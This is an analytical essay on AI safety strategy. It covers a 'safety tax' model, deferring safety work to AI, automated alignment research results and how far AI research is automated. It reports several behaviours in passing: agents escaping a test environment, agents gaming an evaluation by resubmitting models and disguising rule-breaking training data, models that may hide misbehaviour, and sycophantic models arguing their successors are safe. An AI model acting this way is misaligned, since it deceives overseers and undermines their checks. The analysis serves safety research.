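A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let x be the share of its research resources that a company spends on safety, and t the amount of safety work it needs for each unit of capability work. AI multiplies the productivity of capability research by c and that of safety research by s. The company does enough safety work if

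s·x ≥ t·c·(1 − x)

which means that

x ≥ t·c / (s + t·c)

The figures in the table are invented.

| Stage | t | c | s | Share needed for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early AGI | 0.1 | 2 | 2 | 9% |
| Moderate superintelligence, safety research lags | 1 | 20 | 5 | 80% |
| Moderate superintelligence, safety research keeps up | 1 | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| Strong superintelligence | 0.1 | 100 | 100 | 9% |

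Few companies would spend 80% of their research budget on safety while they had competitors. Better automation of safety research lowers the share they need to spend. AI that helps companies and governments reach agreements doesn't lower that share, but might make them able to spend it. Both have to arrive before the required share peaks, so the order in which capabilities are developed could matter a lot even if the final level of technology is the same.

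The shape of this curve is a guess. The July attack on Hugging Face is some evidence against a low tax for early systems, because agents well short of superintelligence escaped their test environment, though they came nowhere near acquiring lasting power. The later fall in the tax is even harder to predict, since it depends on people getting through the middle period and on no new kind of AI making earlier safety methods obsolete.

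Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* also expects safety to require little extra effort eventually, but gives a very wide range for the period before that. Keeping AI safe enough to manage its own successors might take anywhere from almost no extra effort to ten times as much effort as advancing capabilities. Redwood thinks this work benefits more from extra thinking, relative to computing power, than capability research does. If so, plentiful AI labour would reduce the extra effort that safety requires.

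### Better judgement for safety research

Redwood Research considers a company that is running out of time and has to let AI do nearly everything, including aligning its successors, dealing with outside threats and deciding on strategy. Redwood regards this as hugely risky and would much rather have more time. If more time isn't available, it thinks the company should hand over to AI that is only slightly more capable than the job requires. Weaker AI is less likely to scheme and easier to oversee, and it might still run more than 30 times faster than a person.

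The AI would have to be good at conceptual reasoning, which means reasoning about questions whose answers nobody can check directly. For example, it might have to judge whether evidence that a safety method works on one model also applies to a much stronger model. Companies may neglect this skill because nobody can test strategic judgement the way they can test a program. Without special effort, AI might not become good enough at this until its other abilities are already very dangerous. Redwood therefore wants AI to become able to fully automate safety work earlier relative to more dangerous milestones. It would prefer not to speed up those milestones, but concedes that some general acceleration may be unavoidable.

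The main objection is that capability research needs the same skill. Suppose safety researchers spend 60% of their time on work that needs this kind of judgement, and capability researchers spend 20%. AI then makes that part twice as fast:

| | Safety research | Capability research |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time that needs judgement | 60% | 20% |
| Overall speed-up | 1.43× | 1.11× |
| Further speed-up if AI had already made everything else ten times faster | 1.88× | 1.56× |

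In the earlier example, safety research had 11 years of work left and AGI research had 10. With these speed-ups, safety research would finish in 7.7 years and AGI research in 9, so the proposal would succeed. But if capability researchers spent half their time on judgement, AGI research would finish in 7.5 years and still come first.

The bottom row counts against the proposal. As AI takes over the routine work, judgement becomes the main bottleneck in both fields, and safety research loses some of its advantage. This seems to be happening already. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its model Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in choosing goals, in both engineering and research. A method that closed those gaps would help safety researchers, but it would also remove one of the main constraints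 on capability research.

Targeting a narrower skill, such as philosophy, might avoid some of the overlap. But a model that gets much better at philosophy may also get better at other messy questions, and even if it doesn't, developers could reuse the training method. Chain-of-thought prompting once looked like a modest way to get more careful answers, and laboratories later built reasoning models on the same idea. The objection would be considerably weaker if there were a few clear cases where a method improved a language model at one narrow kind of reasoning and was useless for other kinds.

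If companies neglect conceptual reasoning, it is one of the areas where outsiders could most easily speed them up. Supporters who say companies neglect it will therefore find it hard to also argue that outsiders are unlikely to speed up companies that already spend billions on capability.

Better judgement also doesn't make an AI trustworthy. A model that tells its developers what they want to hear might use better reasoning to write a more persuasive case that its successor is safe. Work on reducing this tendency would help with any plan to hand research over to AIs, and would probably advance capabilities less than work on improving judgement.

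The proposal works best if the leading company uses the improvement to hand over to a weaker model than it otherwise would. If the company instead keeps training until a fixed date, it gets an equally powerful model with better judgement, which might also be better at scheming. If people insist on checking everything the AI does, their checking limits the pace and better judgement adds little. The case is therefore reasonable for a company that has a lead and is willing to stop early, but much weaker for publishing a method that every company can use.

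### What automated safety research has achieved

Companies can also redirect their existing AI labour to safety research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and the agents outperformed human researchers. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an agent that reduced faults such as sycophancy and political bias with little human help.

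The August 2026 study *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* covered ten such failures, including deception, jailbreaks and reward hacking. For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix a small open model with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and shared the result. They continued until their results stopped improving, for up to 48 hours.

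The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap to a perfect score it closed:

gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A method that raises a score from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and the researchers combined them with a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve one benchmark got zero overall. The agents never saw the test questions and weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's scores for general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

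The agents succeeded on all ten faults. Anthropic reports that they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. Their top methods also improved results on a benchmark that the agents hadn't been told about, and the selected methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger.

#### The comparison with people

For seven of the ten faults, 28 safety researchers contributed 30 ideas. The researchers averaged two and a half years' experience and could spend up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap over several runs, while the six people who worked on it closed an average of 20%.

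This comparison favors the agents, as the researchers who ran it acknowledge. People couldn't test or revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. Experienced researchers would very likely have done better if they had been able to run a few experiments.

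Cost is a better argument for using the agents. Each cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the chips for training, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. In the same study, 30 new runs that started from a human idea did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. For problems like these, people may only need to choose good benchmarks and check the results.

#### How far the result extends

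The study's title limits its claim to "well-characterized" failures, unlike the title of the blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner). The narrower title is the right one, because an agent has no score to improve if a failure is new or too rare for anyone to have built a benchmark for it.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* gives a reason to expect less success elsewhere. AI systems may try to hide their misbehaviour, which would make it hard to tell whether safety was improving. The paper raises this only as a possibility. It suggests that companies separately track how much AI speeds up safety research and capability research, using staff surveys or controlled experiments.

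Harder problems would also take longer to test. At 30 minutes each, 150 attempts shared among five agents take 15 hours of training. If a fault appeared only after an agent had worked for three days, the same number of attempts would take 90 days. Capability researchers face long tests too, but they can usually tell whether the task succeeded. The August study lists as one concern that alignment may keep improving, but more slowly than capability.

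Its monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of the cheating agents resubmitted an unchanged model to get a lucky score, but some disguised training data that broke the rules. The agents didn't try very hard to avoid detection, so the low rate is weak evidence about a model that tries hard to hide its cheating.

The study doesn't measure capability side effects either. It rejects methods for lowering capability but not for raising it. The system for running the agents may have a larger side effect than any of the methods, since a developer could probably use the system for ordinary AI research by replacing the safety benchmarks with capability benchmarks. Anthropic has released the code so that others can build on it.

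Another experiment is more relevant to future models. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it closed 65% of the gap in simulated conversations, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The early version had already received some alignment training, and both figures cover only the ten faults Sonnet was trying to fix. Still, the result suggests that safety researchers don't always need an AI as strong as the one they want to align.

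### How much AI research is automated

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. AI at least collaborated closely with people in more than 90% of the work, but wasn't fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

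Anthropic calculated Claude's share of its AI R&D work from internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that companies have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks. The rise from 1% to 26% is large enough that some of it is almost certainly real, but comparing different companies' figures would mean little.

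Having AI do a high share of the work also doesn't translate directly into speed. The Next Web reports that as Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, human review became the bottleneck. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

Outside checks have found problems with earlier figures. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's risk report from February, it concluded that a survey about model use gave little evidence about the overall risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size and question framing, and its own research had shown that people answer such questions inaccurately. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it.

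Anthropic also reports that in one week of July, safety work received about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development, and about 12% of the portion used by AI-driven research. Anthropic calls these estimates conservative and points out that some safety research needs people more than chips. Even so, most of Anthropic's AI labour seems to go to capability research, although the company calls for slower progress.

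### When slowing and redirecting support each other

Safety research gets such a small share of computing power that a modest shift would increase it greatly. If Anthropic moved another 6% of its research computing power from capability to safety, the amount for safety would double, and capability research would lose only about a sixteenth of its own. Safety research wouldn't necessarily go twice as fast, but it could speed up a lot while capability research slowed only slightly.

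UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capability work to teams in areas such as safety and monitoring during the delay to its next training run, and that more than 100 others were in the process of moving. The run will start at least six weeks late, but Lifland estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, because the company's other research continues. If the engineers stay in their new jobs, the transfer may matter more than the delay.

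Waiting periods also redirect work, because safety researchers can use each new model during the wait while capability researchers can't. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers Anthropic's 14-day wait hopelessly short and wants development to stop. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that dangerous AI is six generations of models away, so the waits would total only 84 days. Over the same six generations, a 90-day wait would give safety researchers about a year and a half of this earlier access.

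The two approaches compete when safety research needs stronger models. Suppose a company has 12 months before a rival catches up. Its safety team completes one unit of work a month with the current model and would complete 1.5 with the next one, which takes four months to build. If the company keeps the current model, the team completes 12 units. If it builds the new one, the team completes 4 units during the build and 12 in the remaining eight months, or 16 in all. The stronger model is therefore worth building only if making it safe takes fewer than 4 more units, and at the peak of the safety tax it could easily take more than that.

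Slowing and redirecting AI development can compete under a compute cap. Under Larsen and Dean's version, training a model to reason better about alignment would use up part of the capped compute. A regulator could exempt such training, but companies would then have a reason to describe ordinary reasoning research as safety work. Redwood Research warns about a related bias, in which companies use safety as an excuse to keep scaling up their models.

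Timing could resolve some of the conflict. Forecasting tools and automated work on measurable faults are useful now and don't require a more capable frontier model, so companies could put more AI labour into them while also slowing down. Training better general judgement is riskier. Much of its benefit comes from being able to stop at a weaker model, so it makes more sense once a law or an agreement allows the leading company to stop.
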